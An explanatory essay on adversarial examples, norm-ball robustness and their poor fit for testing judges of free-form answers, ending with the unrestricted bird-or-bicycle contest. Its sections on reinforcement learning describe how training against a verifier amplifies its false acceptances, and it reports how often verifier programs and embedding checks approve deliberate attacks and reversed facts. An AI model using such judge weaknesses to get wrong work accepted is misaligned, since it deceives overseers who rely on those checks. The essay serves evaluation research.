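# Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples, and what they mean for measuring judges

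## Adversarial examples, norm balls and judges

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that an image classifier correctly labels as a panda and change its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it as something else. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term in this narrow sense, for a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that covers any input an adversary supplies in order to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles something the model handled correctly. The distinction matters much more than in the panda example when the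 target is a judge, meaning a person or model that grades answers to questions, because whoever writes an answer can usually write anything.

### The norm ball and robust accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that give each pixel's brightness in each colour. The list is written x, and the image's true label y. Researchers define "a small change" by measuring the distance between x and an altered version with a norm. The most common choice is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list. Another is the Euclidean norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε (epsilon) of x. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ε under the maximum norm is 8/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so each number can move up or down by up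 to eight levels.

The robust accuracy of a classifier f at distance ε is then

$$\text{RobustAcc}_\varepsilon(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

The indicator on the right equals 1 if the classifier gives x′ the correct label and 0 if it does not. The minimum picks out the worst result anywhere in the ball, so a single misclassified point reduces the whole ball to 0. The expectation averages over labelled inputs. In words, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put it, robust accuracy is the fraction of data points that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. With ε set to zero, only ordinary accuracy on unaltered data remains. (Gilmer and colleagues write the formula the other way up and count errors; one minus their quantity gives this one.)

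A classifier with three features can show how small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies the features by the weights 1, −2 and 1, sums the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. An input of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.3, so the output is "yes". An attacker who wants a "no" and may change each feature by at most 0.1 should move each one in the direction that lowers the score.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on score |
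|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total score | | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The label flips. The score can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.4, so any "yes" with a score above 0.4 stays a "yes" throughout its ball. If four inputs that should all be labelled "yes" score 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2, the classifier gets three right without an attack, a clean accuracy of 75%. Under attack, it is still right on only the inputs at 0.5 and 0.9, so robust accuracy is 50%.

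Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. For a ball of fixed size, the largest possible shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of features. With 3,000 features of the same average weight as in the table, a change of 0.0001 to each would move the score by the same 0.4. Random noise rarely does this because its effects on the score tend to cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every change to move the score in the same direction. In one of their tests, a simple linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

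### Why researchers adopted the ball

Researchers used norm balls partly to avoid labelling each altered image. To count an altered image as an error, a tester has to know its true label, and an attack may try thousands of altered images for each original. If the ball around the original is small enough, every image in it has the original's label. Croce and colleagues use values of ε, the ball's radius, that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same for every input in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on adversarial examples as replacing a human labeler with a heuristic one "that copies labels from nearby points".

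An algorithm can also search the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated attack and defence as parts of one problem. The attacker looks for the point in the ball where the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) is highest, and training adjusts the model to make this highest loss as low as possible on average. The paper's search method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the ball and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel. It takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the ball, and repeats. For a handful of test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is fair evidence, but not proof, that the search comes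 close to the worst case. An attack may fail because it is weak, so any robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper bound on the true figure.

A fixed ε also makes results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce and colleagues, runs the same four attacks at the same distance on every model and lists clean and robust accuracy side by side. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, all tested at 8/255, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. So for about one photograph in four, the most robust model misclassifies either the photograph itself or a version of it that differs by no more than eight brightness levels. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of robustness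 a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. They also consider it necessary but not sufficient for security, and Croce and colleagues agree.

### History, 2013 to 2018

The name "adversarial examples" dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a barely distinguishable image that the network misclassified. Many of these images also fooled networks trained on different data. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the attack to a single step, which made it fast enough to use during training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained networks that kept an accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they had. By July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could point to 18 other defences that later attacks had shown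 to be weaker than first reported, and they doubted that the standard rules matched any real attacker's situation. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, dispute 2013 as the start of this research, since researchers had shown from 2004 onwards that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The spam case is more like attacking a judge than the image case is, because a spammer writes a text and wants a machine to approve it.

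### Judges and their errors

A judge can be written as a function V of a question q and an answer a. If it accepts or rejects answers as correct, it is a verifier, and V(q, a) is 1 or 0. To test it, one needs a reference label c(q, a), the verdict that the tester treats as true. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use essentially this set-up, with a known set of correct solutions for each problem. A verifier can go wrong in two ways:

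$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(V=1 \mid c=0), \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = P(V=0 \mid c=1)$$

The first is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which much of the literature calls the false positive rate. The second is the share of right answers that it rejects.

Reference labels can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and had to discard 45 because their official checking programs had confirmed defects.

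Clean accuracy is how often a judge is right on answers that nobody selected or optimized to get its approval. Even this number depends on who wrote the answers as well as on the judge. Lu and colleagues found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it accepted wrong answers written by itself or by models of its own family. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a verifier that, without any attack, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one.

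Adversarial accuracy is how often the judge is right on answers chosen to make it err, and it has no value until someone states who chooses them and with what budget. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave a formula that transfers easily. They treat the adversary as a function A that takes a test example, and optionally the model, and returns a new example. For a judge, with A(q, V) as the answer that the attacker submits to question q, it becomes

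$$\text{Adv}_A(V) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{V(q,\,A(q,V)) = c(q,\,A(q,V))\}\big]$$

There is no ball in this expression and no centre to copy a label from, and rival definitions differ over what A may do.

Jia and Liang's results show how much a system's score depends on the attacker. They tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph, and their attacker added a distracting sentence that left the correct answer unchanged. One system scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs, measured by overlap with the right answer. It scored 46.9 when the attacker added one random distractor that people had checked for grammar and for consistency with the right answer, and 34.2 when the attacker could try up to five such sentences and keep the most damaging. It scored 2.7 when the attacker could assemble ten words in any order and query the system thousands of times.

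Most attackers want a judge to approve a wrong answer. Against them, adversarial accuracy is one minus the false acceptance rate on the answers they submit, so a judge that rejects everything scores 100%. Adversarial accuracy therefore means little without the acceptance rate for correct answers. Yin and colleagues report both rates for programs that 19 language models wrote to check the work of AI agents. They ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases: reference solutions, valid variants, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. The programs by OpenAI's GPT-6-astra, the best of the 19 models overall, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 7.4% of attacks. Those by GPT-5.6-sol accepted only 0.8% of attacks but rejected over two fifths of valid solutions. On tasks that required checking the state of a software environment, they accepted no attacks and only 23% of valid solutions. Every model's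 programs faced the same attacks, so these rates hold for a fixed attacker. An attacker who studied a particular program first might well do better.

Ordinary training can act as an attacker, even with no person or intent behind the attack. In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The judge may be a reward model, which developers train on human preferences between answers so that it gives each new answer a numerical score. It may also be a verifier, such as a program that compares the final result with an answer key or runs software tests. Gupta and Joshi note that the update amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. Over many rounds, training can therefore act as a search for the judge's mistakes.

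### Kinds of attack without a ball

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker may only change a given input in ways that no person could detect. Less restricted attackers may make any change that preserves the content, or submit any input that carries a required payload, such as the advertisement in a spam message. The least restricted may submit any input at all. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input with a clear true label that the model gets wrong, however the attacker made it and however far it lies from known data. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses "unrestricted" a little more narrowly, for a generated image that replaces a natural one and keeps its meaning for people. An attacker makes a semantic adversarial example by changing features that people can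 name, such as colour, wording or a stated fact, with no limit on the raw distance from the original input.

Three kinds of attack on judges of text recur in the research. The question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" can illustrate all three.

In a generative attack, a model produces the whole input from scratch instead of modifying an existing one. Here, a language model might write a fluent paragraph that gives the year as 1991 and supports it with invented details, and the judge might accept it.

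A paraphrase attack rewords an answer, keeping its meaning but changing the judge's verdict. For example, a judge might reject the wrong answer "It fell in 1991" but accept "1991 was the year it came down". The same sensitivity to wording can hurt an honest writer if the judge accepts the correct answer "It fell in 1989" but rejects "The year was 1989".

A meaning-altering attack changes the correct verdict but not the judge's verdict. For example, a judge accepts "It fell in November 1989" and still accepts the answer after someone changes the final 9 to an 8.

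Jia and Liang attribute paraphrase attacks to oversensitivity, a reaction to differences that do not matter, and meaning-altering attacks to overstability, a failure to react to differences that do. Reducing one can worsen the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers whose output was mathematically guaranteed not to change within a certain norm ball. They found small changes within that ball that led human labelers to put the image in a different class. The classifiers' outputs stayed the same, as guaranteed, and were therefore wrong.

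## Why a limit on the size of the change fits judges poorly

Measuring robustness with a norm ball requires an input with a known label, a distance under which nearby inputs share that label, and some reason to expect the attacker to stay nearby. Photographs roughly meet the first two conditions. The method fits judges of free-form answers poorly for five reasons, which are not equally strong. The answers have no labelled original. Distance in characters does not track their truth, and distance between embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) only partly fixes this. A judge can give the same verdict throughout a ball and still be wrong. Finally, a model that trains against a judge does not stay inside a ball.

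### No labelled original

The usual attack on an image classifier starts with a labelled photograph from a test set. A judge receives a question and an answer. The question may come from a test set, but a person or a model writes the answer from scratch, so there is no earlier version to measure a change against. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about image spam, where spammers compose the whole picture to get past the filter rather than starting from someone else's.

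A tester can supply a centre by choosing an answer to start from. Many benchmarks include a reference answer, and wrong answers that people have already graded would work even better, since most attackers want a judge to accept a wrong answer. The tester could then check whether small edits to a rejected answer get it accepted. This is a reasonable test and can find real faults, but an attacker doesn't have to start from the tester's answers. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. A limit on edits can't stop this, because the attacker makes none. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, someone who submits 20 different wrong answers has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

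Rando and colleagues trace the limit on the size of the change to a peculiarity of image classification. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct label changes too, so researchers needed a limit that would keep the correct label the same. They contrast this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. A harmful output is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no obvious limit to put on the prompt. Judges fall somewhere in between. The right verdict depends on the answer, much as the right label depends on the photograph, but a judge should reject a wrong answer however much it differs from any other text.

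### Distance and truth

One measure of the distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Changing the answer "17 + 25 = 42" to "17 + 25 = 43" is a distance of 1, and it makes the answer wrong. Writing the original out as "seventeen plus twenty-five equals forty-two" keeps it right, but the text grows from 12 characters to 43, so the distance is at least 31.

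No radius excludes the wrong sum and also includes the version in words. The radius must be less than 1 to exclude the wrong sum, and the ball then contains only the original. The version in words is included only if the radius is at least 31, and a ball that large also contains every text of up to 31 characters, including "17 + 25 = 43" and "17 + 25 = 0".

Images have a milder form of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one under any of the usual norms. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal Euclidean size to a photograph of a goldfinch, where one replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds imperceptible noise. A tester working with photographs can usually set the limit so low that no allowed change alters the correct label, but even the smallest possible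 edit to the sum changes the correct verdict.

A more sophisticated distance might do better. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the truth if, for any input, every other input with the same label is closer than any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the distance and one labelled example of each class could label any new input correctly by finding the nearest example. A tester who had such a distance, along with one right and one wrong answer to each question, could grade every other answer perfectly and would not need the judge. The proof does not rule out an imperfect distance that is still good enough for testing, and embeddings are the obvious candidate.

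### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. If this distance followed meaning closely enough, a ball could include the sum written out in words and exclude the one that ends in 43.

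Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested a rule very close to a limit on the size of the change. The task is to check whether a submitted answer could be an honest output of a chain of AI steps whose outputs vary slightly on every run. The checker reruns the step five times on the same question, measures the cosine distance from the submitted answer to each new one, and accepts if the median is at most 0.608. Alimoğlu chose this limit because it best separated repeated answers to one question from answers to different questions. The checker rejected all 14 answers copied from unrelated questions but accepted 27 of 29 confident, false answers to the right question.

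One of the false answers reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles. Its distance from a correct answer was 0.115, and the median distance of honest answers from the reruns was 0.088, so the false answer was hardly further away than an ordinary honest one. Alimoğlu explains that the distance detects a change of topic, and an answer that gets the facts backwards stays on topic.

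Lowering the limit helped somewhat. A fixed limit of 0.437 still accepted all 15 honest answers and caught 9 of the 29 fabrications, but it accepted the inverted battles because it is nearly four times their distance. Alimoğlu also tried a separate limit for each question, based on how much the five reruns differed from one another. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected no honest answers, but it also accepted the inverted battles. Adding reruns did not solve the fixed limit's problem, because more samples estimate the distance more precisely without making it larger.

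These are small numbers from one embedding model, but a much larger test gave a similar result. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each of 8,327 texts with a rewrite that kept its facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, for example a magnesium surface that became a beryllium one. An embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and the model did worse the longer they were. But even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the near-copy was closer on average. After Adeola trained the model specifically to place the rewrite closer, the near-copy was still closer in about 71% of cases.

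Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes the pattern to how people write. Writers usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they paraphrase it faithfully. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness had a similarity of 0.9608 to an instruction to administer it. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

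Embeddings do contain some information about such reversals. When Frias held the overlap in wording constant, the two strongest set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the best threshold varied with the amount of shared wording, and a single threshold had to cover every case. Across 90 combinations of model, threshold and task, the best average of the accuracies on the two classes was 70%. The exact figures are uncertain because Frias used only ten pairs of texts per condition. The results are directly relevant to norm balls because a norm ball is a single threshold on distance.

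Errors that language models make on their own may be even harder to detect than artificial ones. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, calibrated embedding-based detectors to miss only a small share of false statements. The detectors caught 94% of artificial errors with no false alarms, but their false alarm rates on three collections of real model errors were 50%, 88% and 100%.

### Stability and correctness

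Even if we had a good way to measure the distance between answers, a test that limits the size of the change could still measure the wrong thing. A judge that accepts every answer never changes its verdict, so it is perfectly stable under changes of any size, but it also accepts every wrong answer.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of a successful attack by what each one compares with the model's new output. For a judge V and an answer a that an attacker edits into a′, the new verdict is V(a′). A tester can compare it with the old verdict V(a), with the correct verdict for the original c(a), or with the correct verdict for the edited answer c(a′). The edit from "17 + 25 = 42" to "17 + 25 = 43" separates them:

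| The tester compares the new verdict with | Judge that accepts everything | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| the old verdict, V(a) | passes | fails |
| the correct verdict for the original, c(a) | passes | fails |
| the correct verdict for the edited answer, c(a′) | fails | passes |

Only the last comparison gives sensible results. The usual formula for robust accuracy uses c(a), the label at the centre of the ball, for every point in the ball. Diochnos and colleagues note that the three comparisons agree if the original verdict was right and no edit in the ball changes the truth. That is a fair assumption for small changes to photographs.

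Less absurd judges can also look robust by one definition and fragile by another. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules that accept an input only if it meets every condition on a list. Suppose a correct answer has to meet two conditions, but a judge demands those two and 18 irrelevant ones. If each condition holds or fails at random, then by their formula it takes ten changes on average to alter the judge's verdict. It takes no more than three to reach an answer the judge gets wrong, usually a correct answer that it rejects.

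Frias found an always-accepting judge in use in an AI agent system, where an embedding check was meant to catch rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction. The check flagged a rewrite only if similarity fell below 0.60, and none of the 56 altered instructions in the audit scored below 0.832, so it approved all of them, along with all 15 faithful rewrites. A test on faithful rewrites alone would have given it a perfect score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures adversarial robustness and stability under small changes separately, which at least prevents a good score on one from being mistaken for a good score on the other.

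### What limits a policy in training

A policy that trains against a judge is an attacker limited by what it can learn to write. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces, so it can't yet learn an exploit that it never produces. Over many updates, however, its answers can keep changing as long as the changes raise the score, and they don't have to stay close to any particular text.

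Developers do often add a restraint that resembles a ball. They penalize the policy π for moving away from a fixed reference model π₀, usually the policy as it was before training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here U is the judge's score and β sets the weight of the penalty. The second expression, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions over answers, not two texts. If the reference model gives a certain wrong answer to a question once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always gives this answer has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, on that question. The figure is the same whether the answer differs from the right one by a single digit or in every word. The penalty is small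 for a mistake that the reference model makes often and large for a correct proof that it would almost never write.

For this reason, some developers of reasoning models omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training such models, drops it because they may move far from their starting point anyway. *CARE-RFT* (2026) points out that the penalty grows without limit as the reference model's probability for a word approaches zero, and reports larger gains on mathematics problems without it. But removing a small penalty noticeably lowered performance in *SpatialThinker* (2025), which trained a model to reason about space in images.

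Even when present, the penalty may not restrain a policy that has found a flaw in the judge. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studied reference models trained to imitate a trusted policy and found that only a fairly tight limit on divergence would stop the trained policy from reaching nearly the maximum reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty does not solve the problem if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A policy may well have a limit, and a tester should state it. But it limits how improbable the answers become, which has no fixed relation to the distance between two answers.

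### Two critiques of the standard rules

The objection that real attackers don't limit the size of their changes is older than language-model judges. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues listed well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a random example and may change it only within a norm ball. Most of these papers cited security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

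They then went through the examples the papers had offered. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern to put on the sign, but knocking it over is easier and works every time. Malware writers need a program that still does its damage, and are unlikely to limit themselves to small edits of a randomly chosen older program. A forged cheque that only a machine misreads will fail when a bank teller looks at it.

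Gilmer and colleagues also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within the size limit it was trained to withstand. Changing only the background of each image left the digits legible but cut accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that unless one knows what the attacker can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

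A student who wants a judge to give marks for a wrong answer gains nothing by keeping it within a few characters of an earlier answer, and neither does a policy in training. At most, an attacker has to include particular content, such as a specific false conclusion, and a policy in training doesn't have to do even that.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues extended the criticism to language models, arguing that adversarial problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything. They are harder to solve because text is discrete. An attack on an image classifier can raise the loss in many small steps, but automated search over text works poorly, and the attacks people found by hand were still stronger than those found by algorithms. They are harder to evaluate because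 researchers now commonly use another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and this model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the evaluating model can score almost perfectly while failing on exactly the cases that the evaluator misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) later found that many such evaluators did little better than random guessing on the outputs of attacked models.

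For judges of correctness, a successful attack is easy to define when the question has a definite answer, because the attack succeeds if the judge accepts something false. It is still hard to search through all possible texts and to label what the search finds, and for essays or long proofs it is also hard to define success.

### What a norm-ball result can show about a judge

Limiting the size of the change has defenders, including some of its critics. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would generalize. Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, adds in a note to the later one that research on small changes can be useful basic science with possible consequences for security. Rando and colleagues want more problems of this sort for language models, such as attacks restricted to adding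 a prefix of fixed length or making bounded changes to a sentence. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on narrow problems with exact rules, there is little hope for the broader ones.

There is also a simple mathematical reason to take failures inside a ball seriously. Let B be any set of answers to a question q, such as all those within a given distance of a wrong answer that the judge rejects. Then

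$$\min_{a}\; \mathbf{1}\{V(q,a)=c(q,a)\} \;\le\; \min_{a\in B}\; \mathbf{1}\{V(q,a)=c(q,a)\}$$

The left side is the judge's worst result over all possible answers, and the right side is its worst result within B. If a judge rejects a wrong answer but accepts the same answer with an extra space at the end, it has a real fault, and an attacker who can write anything can add that space. A judge that gets every answer in B right may still make errors outside B. Worst-case accuracy within B is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy over all answers, and that limit may be very loose.

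The inequality holds only if the tester uses the correct verdict for each edited answer. If the tester copies the verdict from the original, a proof that the judge is robust can also be a proof that it makes errors. One classifier of handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was guaranteed to be robust on at least 87% of test images. On 100 altered images inside the balls, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with human labelers on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with the labelers on 12%. Similarly, a judge that provably keeps its verdict under every one-character edit of "17 + 25 = 42" must be wrong about either that answer or "17 + 25 = 43".

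A tester can avoid this by allowing only edits that cannot affect the truth, such as extra spaces in a prose answer. A proof for those edits would be useful because it would rule out one simple trick for every answer it covers, but it would not show how the judge handles a fluent false argument that nobody has written yet.

Making a model robust inside a ball can also make it less accurate outside it. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made more errors on ordinary test images than undefended models did, which makes the test set attack easier. They reproduce one comparison in which a defended model was the better choice only if attackers who kept their changes inside the ball were present at least 7.1% of the time. As a partial alternative, they suggest collecting several families of changes that preserve content, training the model on some, and testing it on the rest.

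## The bird-or-bicycle contest, where any image was allowed

In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, six researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a robustness contest between people who build image classifiers and people who try to fool them (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*). Attackers did not have to stay within a set distance of an original image and could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggested taking new photographs, rendering 3D models, combining pictures in an editor or using a generative model.

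The goal was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that mishears who should receive a private message. It can ask if it is unsure of the name, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to the wrong person.

### The rules

A defence is a classifier f that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image x. Let L(x) be the label that the contest's human labelers agree on. If they disagree, or if they find the picture unclear, x has no label and the organizers discard it. A defence has to meet two conditions:

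$$f(x)\in\{L(x),\,\text{abstain}\}\ \text{ for every } x \text{ with a label}, \qquad P_{x\sim\text{clean}}\big[f(x)=L(x)\big]\ge 0.8$$

The condition on the left covers every clear picture of a bird or a bicycle that anyone could make. A single confident mistake on any of them breaks the defence, but this condition lets it abstain for any reason, such as signs that someone has tampered with the image. Without the condition on the right, a program that always abstained would win, so the organizers planned to run each defence on a private set of ordinary photographs. A defence may abstain on up to a fifth of these, and because they are labelled too, it may not get any wrong.

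At least three people would look at each submitted image and decide whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. They were to answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other labeler would say the opposite. The image would count if all of them answered "definitely yes" to one question and "definitely no" to the other. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half of the picture, with nothing covering it or cutting it off. It couldn't be a toy or a drawing, but a photorealistic rendering was allowed. Brown and Olsson discarded pictures such as a bird riding a bicycle to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

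Attackers would get white-box access, meaning the trained model, the code that runs it and the code that trained it. Each team could submit up to ten images a day, and the organizers would publish all the attacks at the end of each week. A new defence had to withstand every attack submitted before it. A review board would pick promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one, or a team could put up the money for its own defence. The first defence to last 90 days after that would win half of the total prize pool.

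### What 90 days without a break would mean

Nobody can check every possible picture of a bird, so the contest uses the 90 days as a substitute for the condition on the left. The limit of ten images a day saves the labelers work but barely restricts the attackers, who have the model and can search for adversarial images on their own machines.

Suppose a defence makes a confident mistake on one in 100,000 ordinary photographs of birds or bicycles. An attacker who runs it on 300,000 such photographs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and needs to submit only that image. Even at the slowest speed the rules allow, one minute per image on one graphics processor, 100 processors would finish the search in about two days. A defence would have to be far more reliable than this to survive such a search, but even a poor one would last 90 days if nobody searched. The small prize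 gives attackers a reason to try, but how much a defence's survival shows still depends on who attacked it and for how long.

The outcome is also pass or fail. Brown and colleagues considered smaller prizes for defences that lasted less than 90 days, but the contest would not have given adversarial accuracy as a percentage. If attackers broke both a new judge and the previous one within a week, a tester would learn little about whether the new one was somewhat better.

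### The share of all images inside the balls

To show how little a norm ball covers, Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible images lies in a ball around some image in the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 pixels, and each can take 256 values. If an attacker may move each pixel by up to 16 levels, it can take about 32 values. There were 40,152 test images. If their balls don't overlap, the share is

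$$\frac{40{,}152\times 32^{52{,}441}}{256^{52{,}441}} \;=\; 40{,}152\times 8^{-52{,}441} \;\approx\; 10^{\,4.6-47{,}358.9} \;\approx\; 10^{-47{,}354}$$

Brown and colleagues give the figure as 10 to the power −4,494, which does not follow from their own inputs. Correcting it would, if anything, strengthen their point, as would counting the three colour values per pixel, which they left out.

Still, volume is a weak argument against norm balls, because almost all of these possible images are random noise, which the contest's labelers would discard. If every clear picture of a bird or a bicycle lay inside one of the balls, the balls would still contain only about 10 to the power −47,354 of all possible images, yet a defence that was right throughout them would be right on every image that counts. The case against norm balls depends on how many clear pictures lie outside them and how easily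 an attacker can produce one, and counting pixel values can't settle either question. A new photograph of a bird is better evidence, because it almost certainly lies outside every ball and anyone with a camera can take one.

The same goes for text. Only a tiny share of all 500-character strings are within a few edits of a given reference answer, but nearly all the others are gibberish. The reason to worry about a judge is that people and models can easily write fluent wrong answers that are far from the reference answer.

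### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organizers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks. The spatial attack tried many rotations and shifts of each picture. The SPSA attack limited how much any pixel could change (a maximum-norm bound). It made small changes to the image and used the resulting shifts in the model's probabilities to estimate which way to change the pixels. The boundary attack used only the model's final choice. It moved an image along the border between the two classes in search of a point close to the original.

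Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's front page, has the main results and an extra test on common image corruptions. The figures are accuracy at 80% coverage, so a model could leave a fifth of the images unanswered.

| Entry | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
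| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | Jan 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The organizers also ran a simpler version with two classes of handwritten digits. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues got every clean digit right, but its accuracy fell to 19.6% against the SPSA attack and 0% against rotations and shifts.

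Zhang and Li's entry used a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adapted to withstand rotations and shifts as well as small changes. The paper includes pictures of bicycles that were altered to fool a network trained this way, and the altered bicycles have obvious bird features. Under the contest's rules, labelers might well have thrown these pictures out as ambiguous. If attacks on a robust model tend to produce unclear images, a rule that discards unclear images makes the model look better, which seems fair here.

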